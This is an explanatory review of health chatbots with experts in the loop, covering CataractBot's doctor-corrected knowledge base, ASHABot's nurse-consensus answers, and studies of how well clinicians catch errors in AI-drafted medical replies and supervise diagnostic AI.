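Patients could read the unverified answer while they waited for an expert to check it. The designers had considered holding back every answer until an expert approved it, but hospital staff expected people to phone the hospital or search online if they had to wait. Some users still checked the unverified answers on Google, and four reported trusting those answers less after seeing a doctor correct one. Ramjee and colleagues suggest that sending only verified answers might suit higher-risk settings such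 as cancer treatment, where patients may prefer to wait rather than risk a wrong answer.

### What the senior surgeon stored

The preprint records 290 decisions about whether to store an answer. The senior surgeon accepted the answer in 205 of them (70.7%), editing it first in about half of those cases. In the journal version, Sachdeva and colleagues report that 73.5% of corrections were approved and that 49.7% of those were stored unedited.

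The surgeon edited hasty replies to one person so that they made sense to others. In 78.85% of cases the surgeon added information, and the stored answers were on average 84% longer than the experts' originals. In 13.33% of cases, the surgeon replaced specific dates, times or staff names with general terms. Other edits removed detail. For example, an operating doctor had told an attendant that the patient could read if comfortable with their existing glasses, or ask about temporary ones at the next review. The stored version kept the permission to read but dropped the qualification.

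A few edits changed the advice itself. When an attendant asked about using a sewing machine after the operation, the operating doctor recommended waiting a month, and the senior surgeon changed this to around three weeks. The operating doctor considered the longer wait right for this patient, but the next patient with the same surgeon would get the shorter recommendation.

The review could also let errors through. During the pilot, the senior surgeon approved a hospital telephone number with an extra digit. The bot stored the number and gave it to three people before someone fixed it, whereas a wrong reply from a coordinator would have misled only one. The approval also gave the wrong number priority over any correct one in the original documents.

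The surgeon was less likely to store logistical corrections than medical ones, probably because many logistical answers applied to only one patient. In the journal version's counts, the surgeon stored 59 of 124 logistical corrections (48%) and rejected 50. Excluding cases where the bot had replied "I don't know", the surgeon stored 78 of 112 medical corrections (70%) and rejected 14.

### Answers that apply to one patient

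Over a third of all logistical questions came on the day before surgery, when patients wanted to know when to arrive. A coordinator could look up the time and reply, but "9 am tomorrow" would be wrong for most of the people who asked next. A general answer would leave out the time, which was the only part the patient needed. The surgeon therefore had to keep such corrections out of the shared knowledge base.

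The designers did not connect the bot to patients' records because they feared that the model might leak personal information. The bot therefore could not look up the time on its own, and it replied "I don't know". Some attendants then asked again or tapped one suggested question after another, with one attendant tapping nine.

Coordinators fell behind, and the preprint describes 25.14% of logistical questions as ignored, compared with 1.26% of medical ones. Together, these are 149 questions, 18 more than the journal version lists without a verdict. The preprint's other figures account for the difference, showing 18 cases in which an expert marked the answer as wrong but never supplied a correction. In those cases, the patient would have received a red cross and a promise of a better answer.

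Sachdeva and colleagues attribute this to the surge of questions before surgery, the repetition, and a lack of incentive. A doctor who explains when patients can exercise may save colleagues from answering the question again, but a coordinator who gives out an appointment time will still get the same question from other patients. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test whether workload or incentive mattered more.

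They propose letting the bot query the hospital's patient management system to look up the time for each patient, so nobody would need to correct it. Five of the six experts in the pilot favoured access to patient data, but some patients objected on privacy grounds. A smaller step would be to save a coordinator's reply to a patient's question and reuse it for that patient and their attendant until the surgery is over. A coordinator would still have to answer the question the first time, but the bot could answer it after that, provided the software discarded the saved reply if the hospital changed the schedule.

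### Ten days or two weeks

Patients often asked how soon after surgery they could wash their hair, which they called taking a head bath. The bot first answered 10 days, and an operating doctor approved this. Another doctor corrected the same advice to "Ideally wait for 2 weeks." The senior surgeon added this correction to the knowledge base too, so it contained both figures. After that, the bot sometimes answered 10 days, sometimes two weeks, and sometimes 10 to 14 days, and doctors kept correcting it to whatever they preferred.

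In the journal version, Sachdeva and colleagues trace such inconsistencies to the three chunks that the bot receives for each question. A small change in wording can change which chunks the retriever picks, with roughly these results:

| Advice in the retrieved chunks | Likely answer | Doctor who prefers 10 days | Doctor who prefers 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days only | 10 days | Approves | Corrects |
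| 2 weeks only | 2 weeks | Corrects | Approves |
| Both | Either, or "10–14 days" | May correct | May correct |

Each correction produces another candidate for the evening spreadsheet. If the surgeon approves it, the store gains another entry on a question it already answers in two ways. The instruction to prefer new entries over original documents doesn't resolve a conflict between two new entries. Gumma and colleagues describe the same kind of instruction, which ranks updates above the original sources but not against each other.

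In the *DILBot* slides, Jain, the project's lead researcher, lists contradictory updates as a problem and offers three solutions. A language model can rewrite the affected chunks, much as ERASE does, or the software can put dated corrections in a separate file or attach them to the relevant chunks. Dates would work well for a pharmacy's closing time, where the newer fact replaces the older one, but poorly for the head bath, because both doctors still hold their views. If the chatbot always followed the newest correction, the advice for every patient would depend on which doctor typed one last.

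Sachdeva and colleagues propose separate sections of the knowledge base for each doctor. The software already knows who will operate on each patient, so it could search the shared documents, K₀, together with that doctor's section, K_d:

r = M(s, q, Γ(q, K₀ ∪ K_d))

A patient whose surgeon prefers two weeks would then never see the 10-day entry unless someone had left it in K₀. The preprint also suggests standard answers with blanks for doctors to fill in. The shared text might read "You can take a head bath ___ after surgery", and each surgeon would fill in the time once. This seems more practical, since the answers would differ only on the few points where doctors disagree.

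If every doctor had a full section, each section would receive far fewer corrections, because the experts supplied 301 in 24 weeks and the medical ones would be divided among four operating doctors. If one doctor filled a gap about yoga, the other three doctors' patients would not benefit unless someone moved the answer into the shared section. Someone would have to decide whether each correction was a fact or a preference, which is much like the senior surgeon's current job.

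When a second doctor checks an answer for a busy colleague, the second doctor's correction should not automatically go into the colleague's section. An approval should not count as a preference either. In the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, one surgeon left unchanged a draft that allowed a head bath after one week because it was "not completely wrong", although this surgeon would normally say two. A section built from approvals would wrongly record one week as that surgeon's preference.

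Another surgeon in that experiment expected the hospital to prefer one standard guideline for matters such as the date of the first check-up. If the choice between 10 days and two weeks makes no medical difference, the surgeons could agree on one figure, and the knowledge base would need only one entry. If the right date depends on the type of operation or the patient's condition, the entry should name the operation or condition rather than the doctor. Sachdeva and colleagues did not test separate sections, so it is unclear how often doctors would still have corrected the bot.

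Their simpler recommendation, which would help under any of these arrangements, is to show the senior surgeon clearly what the knowledge base already contains on a topic before adding anything new. A surgeon who sees both "10 days" and "2 weeks" can at least ask the two doctors about the difference.

### Whether the corrections caused the improvement

Experts approved 65.60% of the bot's answers in the first four weeks of the deployment and 84.62% in the last four. Both versions of the study call this an increase of about 19%, but it is 19 percentage points. The journal version attributes the rise to the doctors' edits in its abstract, but states in its limitations section that the study had no control group or baseline.

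A shift from logistical to medical questions could have raised the figure, because experts approved medical answers more often, but it is unlikely to explain most of the rise. If the approval rates had stayed at 84.5% for medical answers and 69.5% for logistical ones throughout, even a change from only logistical questions to only medical ones would have added just 15 points. If unjudged answers count as not approved, the gap between the rates is about 31 points, but the logistical share of questions would still have had to fall by some 60 percentage points, and it was 29% over the whole study.

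The mix of questions could have changed in less obvious ways. Over a third of messages were questions that the bot suggested and users tapped, and some of these may have been easier for the bot to answer. The bot's results would also have looked better in a month with fewer unclear questions, or fewer about individual schedules, regardless of what the knowledge base contained.

A more serious concern is that the experts who corrected the bot also judged its later answers, and they knew it was meant to be learning from them. A doctor is likely to approve an answer that repeats the doctor's own advice. This agreement benefits a hospital that wants the bot to follow its doctors, but it is not independent evidence of medical accuracy. Doctors may also become more lenient over time, and the surgeon who let the one-week advice stand is an example of how this could happen. One doctor in the pilot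 thought the answers had improved and reported "mostly just saying yes", but that could be because the bot was better or because the doctor was checking less strictly.

The share of "I don't know" replies is better evidence, because it does not depend on an expert's verdict. It fell by 7.84 points over the study, which would account for about two-fifths of the total rise if approved answers had replaced all of those replies. A fall is expected if experts were filling gaps in the knowledge base. But gaps caused only 37.5% of the "I don't know" replies, while questions about individual patients caused 29.4%, so a change in what people asked could have contributed here too.

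The project had most of what it needed for a stronger test. Gumma and colleagues recorded which version of the knowledge base the bot used for each question. Researchers could give GPT-4 the questions from the last month twice, once with the original knowledge base and once with the final one. Doctors who had not written the corrections could then grade both sets of answers without knowing which was which. This would keep the questions, the model and the graders the same. Gumma and colleagues instead used their data to compare 24 models on questions whose answers the doctors had approved without changes.

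The corrections probably caused some of the improvement, since "I don't know" replies fell and many of the corrections added missing information. The published evidence doesn't show how much they caused, so the 19-point figure isn't a reliable measure of their effect.

### Less correcting, but the same amount of checking

Even if the 19-point rise is real, it would save the doctors less time than it might seem to, because they would still have to check every answer. Checking 100 answers at 15 to 20 seconds each takes about half an hour. Each correction adds roughly 1.6 minutes, so 19 fewer corrections would save about half an hour. As a rough estimate, the total would fall by about a third, from 85 minutes to 55, not counting the senior surgeon's evening review.

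The bot has since spread to Sankara's hospitals in Hyderabad and Jaipur. Jain's slides report more than 7,500 questions and an approval rate above 90%. *Lessons from deploying HealthBots with experts-in-the-loop*, a later talk by Ho and Jain, reports more than 10,000 questions in total, with over 20 doctors checking answers. The higher approval rate is encouraging, but like the earlier rate, it may depend on the mix of questions and who graded the answers.

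To reduce how much doctors have to check, the developers have begun to reuse answers that a doctor has already verified. According to the slides, the software first removes personal information, checks that the answer applies to other patients, and generates other phrasings of the question. When a new question arrives, the software retrieves the 20 most similar stored questions, ranks them, and checks whether an existing answer is suitable and complete. The patient then sees the earlier answer and can say whether it answers their question.

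This resembles a semantic cache, with extra checks against a false match. Asking the patient is a sensible way to catch an answer about the wrong topic, but a patient can't tell whether their own surgeon would have given different advice. Ho and Jain demonstrate the feature with a question about washing hair after surgery. The bot suggests waiting three days, a doctor corrects this to two weeks, and the software offers the verified answer to another patient who asks about shampoo. If that patient's surgeon is one of those who recommend 10 days, the patient will get a colleague's advice that their own surgeon hasn't checked.

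## ASHABot, which combines the answers of several experts

CataractBot relies on one doctor at a time, so its corrections can contain that doctor's preferences or typing mistakes. ASHABot sends a question to several experts and combines their replies. Microsoft Research and Khushi Baby, an Indian non-profit organisation, built it on the same open-source platform as CataractBot. In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues (2024) describe its design and a trial in rural Rajasthan.

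The bot serves Accredited Social Health Activists, or ASHAs. India has nearly a million of these community health workers, each responsible for about 1,000 people. They visit pregnant women and newborns, and advise families on vaccination, contraception and anaemia. An ASHA is a volunteer with three or four weeks of initial training, and the government pays her by the task. Her supervisor is an auxiliary nurse-midwife, a government employee with 18 months of training. Each nurse-midwife supervises ASHAs in several villages and typically meets them once a week, so many of their questions have to wait. ASHAs don't ask some questions at all because they fear a scolding or find the subject embarrassing.

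### How a question reaches the nurses

The knowledge base started with the government's seven-part training course for ASHAs. Khushi Baby then tried 197 questions that ASHAs often ask. The bot could not answer 76 of them, mainly because of gaps in the documents, so the team added material on those topics. A new question now goes through these steps:

1. The ASHA types or records a question on WhatsApp, or taps one that the bot suggests. GPT-4 receives her Hindi wording, an English translation and the retrieved passages.
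2. If the passages contain the answer, GPT-4 replies immediately. If not, the bot replies that it does not know and will ask the nurses.
3. The software asks several nurses whether they are willing to answer. Those who tap Yes get the question, along with the ASHA's recording if she spoke it, and reply by text or voice. The ASHA does not see their names.
4. GPT-4 sets aside greetings and irrelevant replies. If fewer than three relevant replies remain, the software asks more nurses.
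5. With three or more, GPT-4 looks for details that cannot all be true. If it finds none, it merges the replies. If it finds a conflict, it counts the nurses on each side and keeps the most common version. After a tie, the software asks more nurses.
6. The ASHA receives a short answer in simple language, which leaves out minority views. Doctors on the research team decide whether to add the information to the knowledge base.

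CataractBot's doctors check every answer, but ASHABot's nurses see only the questions that the bot could not answer. The bot answered about 84% of clinical questions in the trial without the nurses, which saved them a lot of work but meant that no expert saw the answers it got wrong.

In a pilot, Khushi Baby's field staff reviewed the bot's replies and found that 9 of 299 answers were wrong, not counting "I don't know" replies. Three of the nine errors came from discrepancies in government-approved documents, such as inconsistent doses. The team fixed these by adding doctor-verified answers and instructing the bot to prefer recent updates. At the same 3% error rate, about 40 of the 1,348 answers the bot gave by itself in the trial would have been wrong, and the ASHAs would have had to notice the errors themselves. The true number may well be higher, since two doctors who graded samples of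 the bot's answers scored their accuracy at 94% and 85%.

### What counts as agreement

GPT-4 combines the replies by following a long prompt with worked examples. In one example, shortened here to three replies, an ASHA asks how to use a contraceptive pill called Mala N. One nurse replies that a woman should start on the fifth day of her period, another that she should take one pill a day, and a third mentions both. All three replies are relevant and none contradicts another, so the ASHA gets an answer with both instructions.

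The rule requires three relevant replies, but a fact can go into the answer if only one nurse mentions it and nobody contradicts it. The full example has seven replies, and its sample answer describes a pack of 21 white and 7 black pills. Only one nurse mentioned black pills, and another referred to a red one, yet the example labels the replies unanimous.

In another example, an ASHA asks how much she will be paid for a sterilisation and when. Five nurses reply, and they disagree on both points:

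| Detail | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 600 rupees: 4; 700 rupees: 1 | 600 rupees |
| Time until payment | One month: 2; two months: 2 | Tie |

The tie blocks the whole answer, so the ASHA does not learn the amount either, although four of the five nurses agreed on it. That amount may be wrong, because one of the four linked the 600 rupees to the Janani Suraksha Yojana, a government scheme to promote hospital births, not sterilisations.

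The prompt describes the winning version as the majority, but its code only checks that one option has more votes than any other. Two votes out of five would win if the other three nurses each gave a different figure.

GPT-4 can also reconcile conflicting answers without a vote. Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues (2025) give an example in their *ASHABot* conference slides. An ASHA asks about the side effects of Antara, a contraceptive injection, at 9:30. An hour later one nurse replies, "Nothing dont worry", and by 13:39 others have mentioned irregular periods, weight gain, dizziness and stomach pain. At 13:40 the ASHA receives GPT-4's combined answer, that there are "no serious side effects", followed by a list of possible ones. This is a reasonable reading of the replies, but no nurse had said whether the side effects were serious.

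### The trial produced 19 combined answers

The trial ran for 107 days between May and August 2024, with 20 ASHAs and 15 nurses in Salumbar district. The ASHAs sent 1,761 messages, 1,040 of them by tapping a suggested question. One ASHA sent 555 messages and two sent none. The bot classified 1,612 messages as clinical questions and replied "I don't know" to 264 of them.

The software sent the nurses 6,915 requests for help with those 264 questions, about 461 per nurse. The nurses tapped Yes on 1,491 of the requests (22%) and sent 788 messages, 244 of which came from one nurse. Only 19 of the questions (7%) received a combined answer.

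On average, a nurse took 31 hours to reply and a combined answer took 59 hours to reach the ASHA, whereas CataractBot's doctors took 160 minutes. The times varied widely, so a few very late replies probably raised both of ASHABot's averages. Even so, the ASHAs had typically found an answer elsewhere by the time the combined one arrived, and often overlooked it.

Ramjee and colleagues attribute the low number of combined answers to a shortage of replies, which averaged 2.28 per question when the rule required three. This is probably only part of the explanation. The number of replies varied between questions (standard deviation 1.76), so a fair number probably did get three or more. Irrelevant or conflicting replies may have kept some of those questions from getting a combined answer.

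Because there were so few combined answers, the doctors had little to add to the knowledge base. The paper does not report how many answers they approved or whether any later question benefited, so the trial does not show how well the bot performed after feedback. When the bot asked ASHAs whether an answer was helpful, 95.7% of their responses were Yes, but these were mostly about answers it gave without the nurses.

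### Why the nurses left questions unanswered

The researchers interviewed 18 ASHAs and 10 nurses. They chose nurses who had answered at least two questions, so the interviews leave out any who ignored the bot completely.

Most of the nurses saw no incentive to take on one more online task. Some felt overwhelmed by the number of questions or found them too basic, and one complained of "so many silly questions" from experienced ASHAs. Others worried about their reputations. A nurse who did not know an answer usually ignored the question rather than admit this on record.

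Unclear questions were another obstacle. An ASHA might ask about a dose without saying whether the patient was a mother or a newborn, and the nurse could not ask her to clarify through the bot. Transcription errors made this worse. When the software wrote the BCG vaccine as "BCC", one nurse assumed it was a vaccine she had never heard of and skipped the question. The original recordings sometimes helped, but nurses were reluctant to play them in public.

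One nurse skipped a question about how long pregnant women can safely walk, because the answer depends on whether the pregnancy is high-risk. That was responsible, but the vote on such a question then includes only the nurses who were willing to give a simple answer.

Some nurses worked hard to find answers. One asked a hospital doctor about eye donation and reported that it must take place within four hours of death. Another looked up the symptoms of ectopic pregnancy on YouTube and understood them, but had no time to write a summary. The bot thanked nurses for every reply, even a wrong one or "I do not know", but they wanted to know whether they had been right. They suggested that the bot should at least show them their colleagues' answers. Ideally, it would do so only after a nurse has replied, so that she cannot copy.

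### When a majority shares a mistake

The benefit of a vote depends on how often the nurses are right and whether they make their mistakes independently. Suppose each nurse has a probability p of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If three nurses answer independently, the probability that the majority is right is:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p = 0.8, this comes to 0.896, so the vote cuts the error rate from 20% to about 10%. In the trial, however, a combined answer took 59 hours, compared with an average of 31 hours for a single nurse's reply, and 93% of the questions sent to the nurses got no combined answer. For an urgent question, a reply labelled as coming from one nurse would probably have been more useful.

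Voting works well against slips such as the extra digit in CataractBot's stored telephone number, because two other people are unlikely to make the same typing mistake. It works less well when experts share sources. Two of the nurses were neighbours who often worked out answers together and used each other's phones. When they looked up folic acid on Google, their shared answer could count as two votes. If such a pair casts two of three votes, it always wins, and the accuracy in the example falls back to 80%.

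If most nurses believe the same wrong thing, voting makes the result worse. When each nurse has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of three is right only 35% of the time. One ASHA in the trial believed that iron tablets should be taken at night after food. The bot recommended taking them in the morning on an empty stomach, which Ramjee and colleagues consider correct. The ASHA asked her nurse, who shared her belief, and then disregarded the bot's advice.

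No vote took place in that case, but nurses with the same training may well share the misconception. If three of them had given that wrong answer through the bot, it would have sent the answer out as a consensus. ASHAs would probably have believed it, because they tended to trust the bot over their own nurse when the two disagreed. They did so partly because they associated the bot with the government.

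The doctors on the research team are better placed to catch a shared mistake because their training is different. However, they only have to approve what is added to the knowledge base. The ASHA who asked the question gets the combined answer without their approval.

### Later versions and sister bots

The developers have since put a time limit on the process. According to Jain's slides, the software now starts by asking 10 nurses. If it still lacks three relevant replies, it asks 10 more after an hour and another 10 after two hours, and it stops after four hours. By the time of the slides, the project had more than 500 nurses, so each question went to at most 6% of them, a much lighter load than in the trial.

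The trial got roughly one reply for every seven nurses asked, so at that rate asking 30 nurses would produce four or five replies. But many of the trial's replies would have missed a four-hour deadline. Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers* says the combined answers arrive "within hours". Neither source gives the share of questions that now end in a consensus, so it is unclear how much the new rule has helped.

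The bot has spread widely. Jain's slides report more than 2,750 ASHAs and 26,000 questions, and the later talk by Ho and Jain reports more than 11,000 ASHAs and 50,000 questions in five districts of Rajasthan and Maharashtra. That is about nine questions per ASHA in the slides and fewer than five in the talk, compared with 88 messages in the trial. Many of the newer users may have only just joined, or tried the bot once or twice. The talk still describes the experts as a pool of nurses. In December 2026, Khushi Baby's homepage listed three other AI tools under what it was building next, which may only mean that ASHABot was no longer new.

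Of the sister bots, OncoBot serves head and neck cancer patients at a hospital in Manipal, and DRBot serves patients at Sankara Eye Hospital with diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Microsoft describes experts reviewing both bots' answers, but gives no usage or accuracy figures and does not mention a vote. A vote may be less suitable there, because a cancer patient's treatment depends on the individual case, which the doctor in charge knows better than a pool of colleagues would.

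## Clinicians reviewing machine-written answers and the errors they miss

CataractBot's doctors could correct an answer only if they noticed something wrong with it. Measuring how often experts notice errors is hard in a live service because nobody has a complete list of them. Researchers can measure it in a simulation by planting errors in machine-written drafts and counting how many the reviewers remove.

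In 2025, Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area each review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, editing them where necessary before "sending" them. Four drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. One had a typing error in a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses when the child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

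In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-generated drafts, four of them faulty. On average, a doctor missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor fixed all four. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and 15 missed the one involving ketoacidosis. Even so, 90% said afterwards that they trusted the drafts, and 75% considered them safe to use.

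Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited the faulty draft and left the error in. A hospital that counts edits as proof of careful review would overestimate how many errors its doctors catch.

The detection rate could be higher in a real clinic, where doctors may take more care because a real patient will read the reply. It could also be lower. More than a fifth of the drafts in the experiment were faulty, and Biro and colleagues suspect that people become less watchful as a tool becomes more reliable. If they are right, reviewers of a better model's drafts would see fewer errors but miss a larger share of them. Some doctors might also have missed the blood clot without a draft, but the experiment had no group writing unaided to test this.

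### How wrong advice affects experts

Other experiments separate ordinary mistakes from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, summarises a simulated diagnosis task with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to reach the right decision, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without advice.

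Dratsch and colleagues tested whether experience protects against this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes their study, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

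| Radiologists | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at all three experience levels did almost equally well. Experience made a large difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

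Automation bias also grows as an answer becomes harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A wrong closing time is obvious to a pharmacist, but to catch the ketoacidosis, a doctor has to reread the parent's message and work out from the symptoms a diagnosis that the draft never mentions. Showing the model's reasons does not reliably reduce the bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice.

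### Which drafts clinicians use, and what they change

In practice, clinicians often ignore machine-written drafts altogether. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that got no reply, so staff had more text to review.

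Clinicians seem fairly good at discarding the worst drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used a language model to look for errors and found 0.27 per draft in the drafts that clinicians used, against a comparison rate of 0.69. Subtle errors made up a larger share of those that remained, such as failing to direct the patient to urgent care, leaving out what to do if symptoms got worse, or considering too few possible diagnoses. These are all omissions, as in the ketoacidosis case.

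Human review works much better on some other kinds of text. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people checked speech-recognition notes. Misheard words often look odd on the page, so they may be easier to notice than a missed diagnosis in a fluent reply.

In their experiment with nine eye surgeons, mentioned earlier with CataractBot, Sharma and colleagues also recorded how long reviewing takes. The surgeons answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in each of three ways: typing a reply from scratch, editing a GPT-4o draft directly, and giving the model instructions for revising its draft.

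| | From scratch | Direct editing | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts changed | (no draft) | 34 of 144 | 51 of 144 |
| Average time, all answers | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average time, changed drafts only | (no draft) | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Average length | 90 characters | 335 characters | 352 characters |
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Editing a draft took about as long as writing a reply, so the surgeons saved time only when they left a draft unchanged. This gives a busy doctor a reason to let a passable draft through. Sharma and colleagues found that the surgeons let drafts through when they were not completely wrong, and one surgeon worried that the model's answers "can manipulate our thinking". Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which reports on a study of 146,000 patient-doctor conversations, also warns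 that faulty drafts can take up doctors' time.

Other surgeons, who did not know how each answer had been written, rated the answers based on drafts as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those typed from scratch. In the direct-editing group, 110 of the 144 answers were unedited GPT-4o text, so the ratings mainly compare the model's answers with surgeons' very short typed replies and do not show that the editing helped.

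Across both kinds of editing, the surgeons made 63 deletions, 43 additions and 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous statements. One draft told patients not to eat for six hours before surgery. A surgeon corrected this because cataract operations usually need only local anaesthetic, so two hours is enough and patients may have a light breakfast. Another draft wrongly told patients that no needle goes into the eye. Another surgeon pointed out that advice about swimming depends on where patients swim, since rural patients may use borewells and city patients a pool.

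### Supervising a diagnostic chatbot after the conversation

Approving a diagnosis is a larger task than reviewing a reply to one question. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) studies this larger task using AMIE, Google's experimental system for medical conversations. A version called guardrailed AMIE questions the patient but may not give individual medical advice. A second component checks each reply for such advice and rewrites the reply if necessary.

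After the conversation, the system writes a clinical note with possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A supervising doctor sees both beside the full transcript, and can edit the note and message but not the transcript. The doctor then sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient gets no diagnosis until a doctor approves it, whereas CataractBot's patients could read the unverified answer during an average wait of 160 minutes.

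The test used 60 invented cases, with actors as patients. Each actor played the same case three times: once with the AI, once with an early-career doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (clinicians who often work under a doctor's supervision). The AI and the clinicians all followed the same rule against giving advice. Twenty doctors with more experience oversaw the results without knowing who had questioned the patient.

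| Who questioned the patient | Correct diagnosis ranked first | Supervisor accepted the message | Supervisor's edits improved the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrailed AMIE | 81.7% | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 63.3% | 93.3% | 16.7% |
| Early-career doctors | 53.3% | 80.0% | 20.0% |

Supervising AMIE took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study. The saving is approximate because the two figures come from different studies. AMIE's notes took longer to read than the human clinicians' notes, so shorter ones might have saved more time.

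The supervisors improved the diagnosis in only 4 of AMIE's 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Part of the reason is that AMIE made fewer mistakes for them to fix. In all three groups, the number of improved diagnoses was about two-fifths of the number of cases in which the first-ranked diagnosis was wrong. This comparison is crude, because a program checked the ranking and doctors judged the edits, but it suggests that supervisors fixed mistakes about as readily whoever had made them. AMIE also gave them more correct diagnoses, so there were more they could make worse. Vedadi and colleagues note that regression towards the mean could produce the same pattern, since very good notes have more room to get worse.

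The supervisors did better at correcting invented details. AMIE's notes contained these about as often as the human clinicians' notes did, and the supervisors consistently removed them. They had the transcript on the same screen, so they could compare the note with what the patient had said. The transcript could not show which disease the patient had or which test to order. Their edits to AMIE's plans tended to worsen the choice of tests and improve the follow-up arrangements.

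Independent doctors judged that the supervisor had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of AMIE's cases. Some of these judgments probably reflect disagreement between doctors about what a good message contains. The supervisors had no training in the task, did not know what tests the imaginary clinic could offer, and could not contact the patient themselves. They might well do better with practice in a real clinic, but the study gives no reason to assume that a doctor's edits improve a good draft.

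### Whether doctors can still improve a strong model's answers

If doctors improve a weak model's answers but not a strong one's, they may have nothing to add to the strong model's answers. An earlier trial gives some support for this. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial, published in 2024, in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, half of them with access to a language model. The doctors with the model scored 76% and the others 74%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points above the doctors without it. The doctors with access evidently rejected good advice from the model or failed to obtain it, which is the opposite of automation bias.

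Specialists may gain less from a model than other doctors do. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, less-experienced doctors made better diagnoses of rare blood diseases when they saw a model's suggestions, but specialists did not. Biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

The grading method can also make experts look unhelpful. HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, uses a language model to judge whether answers meet criteria written by doctors. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) used these criteria to grade answers before and after revision. Automatic revision worked better with a list of criteria than without one, and best with the doctors' list. Factual qualities such as accuracy and completeness improved most, and communication improved less.

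Suppose a doctor edits two answers to a patient who asks about swimming after cataract surgery, and an answer earns one point for each of four topics it covers: the waiting period, the risk of infection, the use of goggles and the signs that need urgent attention. An older model's answer mentions only the infection risk. The doctor adds the waiting period, which raises the score from 1 to 2. A newer model's answer covers all four topics in eight sentences. The doctor cuts it to "No, not for the first month", which is close to the answer one of Sharma's surgeons wanted, and the score falls from 4 to 1.

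The doctor improved the first answer but made the second much worse by the grading criteria. A patient who wants to know whether to go swimming might still prefer the short answer. A grader following a general list of criteria may also give no credit for local facts, such as the hospital's own fasting rules. If doctors raised an older model's scores on such a test but not a newer one's, part of the reason could be that they tend to shorten long answers.

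Average scores can also hide the errors that matter most. For example, one of 100 otherwise good answers might contain a dangerous mistake. A doctor who removes it but makes ten other answers slightly less complete may lower the average score, yet the review could still be worthwhile.

The grading method is probably not the whole explanation, because doctors judged the diagnoses in the AMIE experiment and also found that the edits seldom helped. In a more convincing test, local doctors would compare each answer before and after editing, without knowing which version was which. They could count the errors removed and the errors introduced separately, so that averaging would not obscure a rare correction of a serious error.

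### Watching chatbots talk to real patients

AMIE has since talked to real patients, under much closer supervision. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 people who used AMIE before an urgent care appointment at a Boston hospital's primary care clinic. A doctor watched every conversation live over a shared screen and could stop it. Afterwards the patient's own clinician received a transcript and summary, and saw the patient as usual.

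The supervisors never had to stop a conversation. They spoke up three times, twice to clarify a medical point and once to correct AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming. Because the study covered only 100 conversations, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The study excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints. Having a doctor supervise every conversation would be far too expensive for routine use.

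The second check was less thorough. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians reported that they had not had a chance to look at the transcript or summary before the appointment. Staff had to store each transcript securely and email it, which took time. Better software could probably fix this, but a planned review can easily be missed, even in a closely supervised study.

Independent doctors rated AMIE's treatment plans and the clinicians' plans as similarly appropriate and safe, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. AMIE had only the conversation to work from, while the clinicians could also ask further questions and knew what their clinic could do.

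Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists, offers an AI coach for use between sessions and has largely given up on reviewing every answer the coach gives. Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* that constant review is unsafe as well as slow, drawing on more than 350,000 of the coach's conversations. They cite research showing that even motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than half an hour.

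In their system, one model talks to the client while a second checks each message for signs of danger, such as thoughts of suicide. If the second model finds a serious concern, the software pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether the client may use the coach again. Another model scores every conversation. Clinicians then review a selection, including safety events, low-scoring conversations, unusually long ones, and a random sample of the rest.

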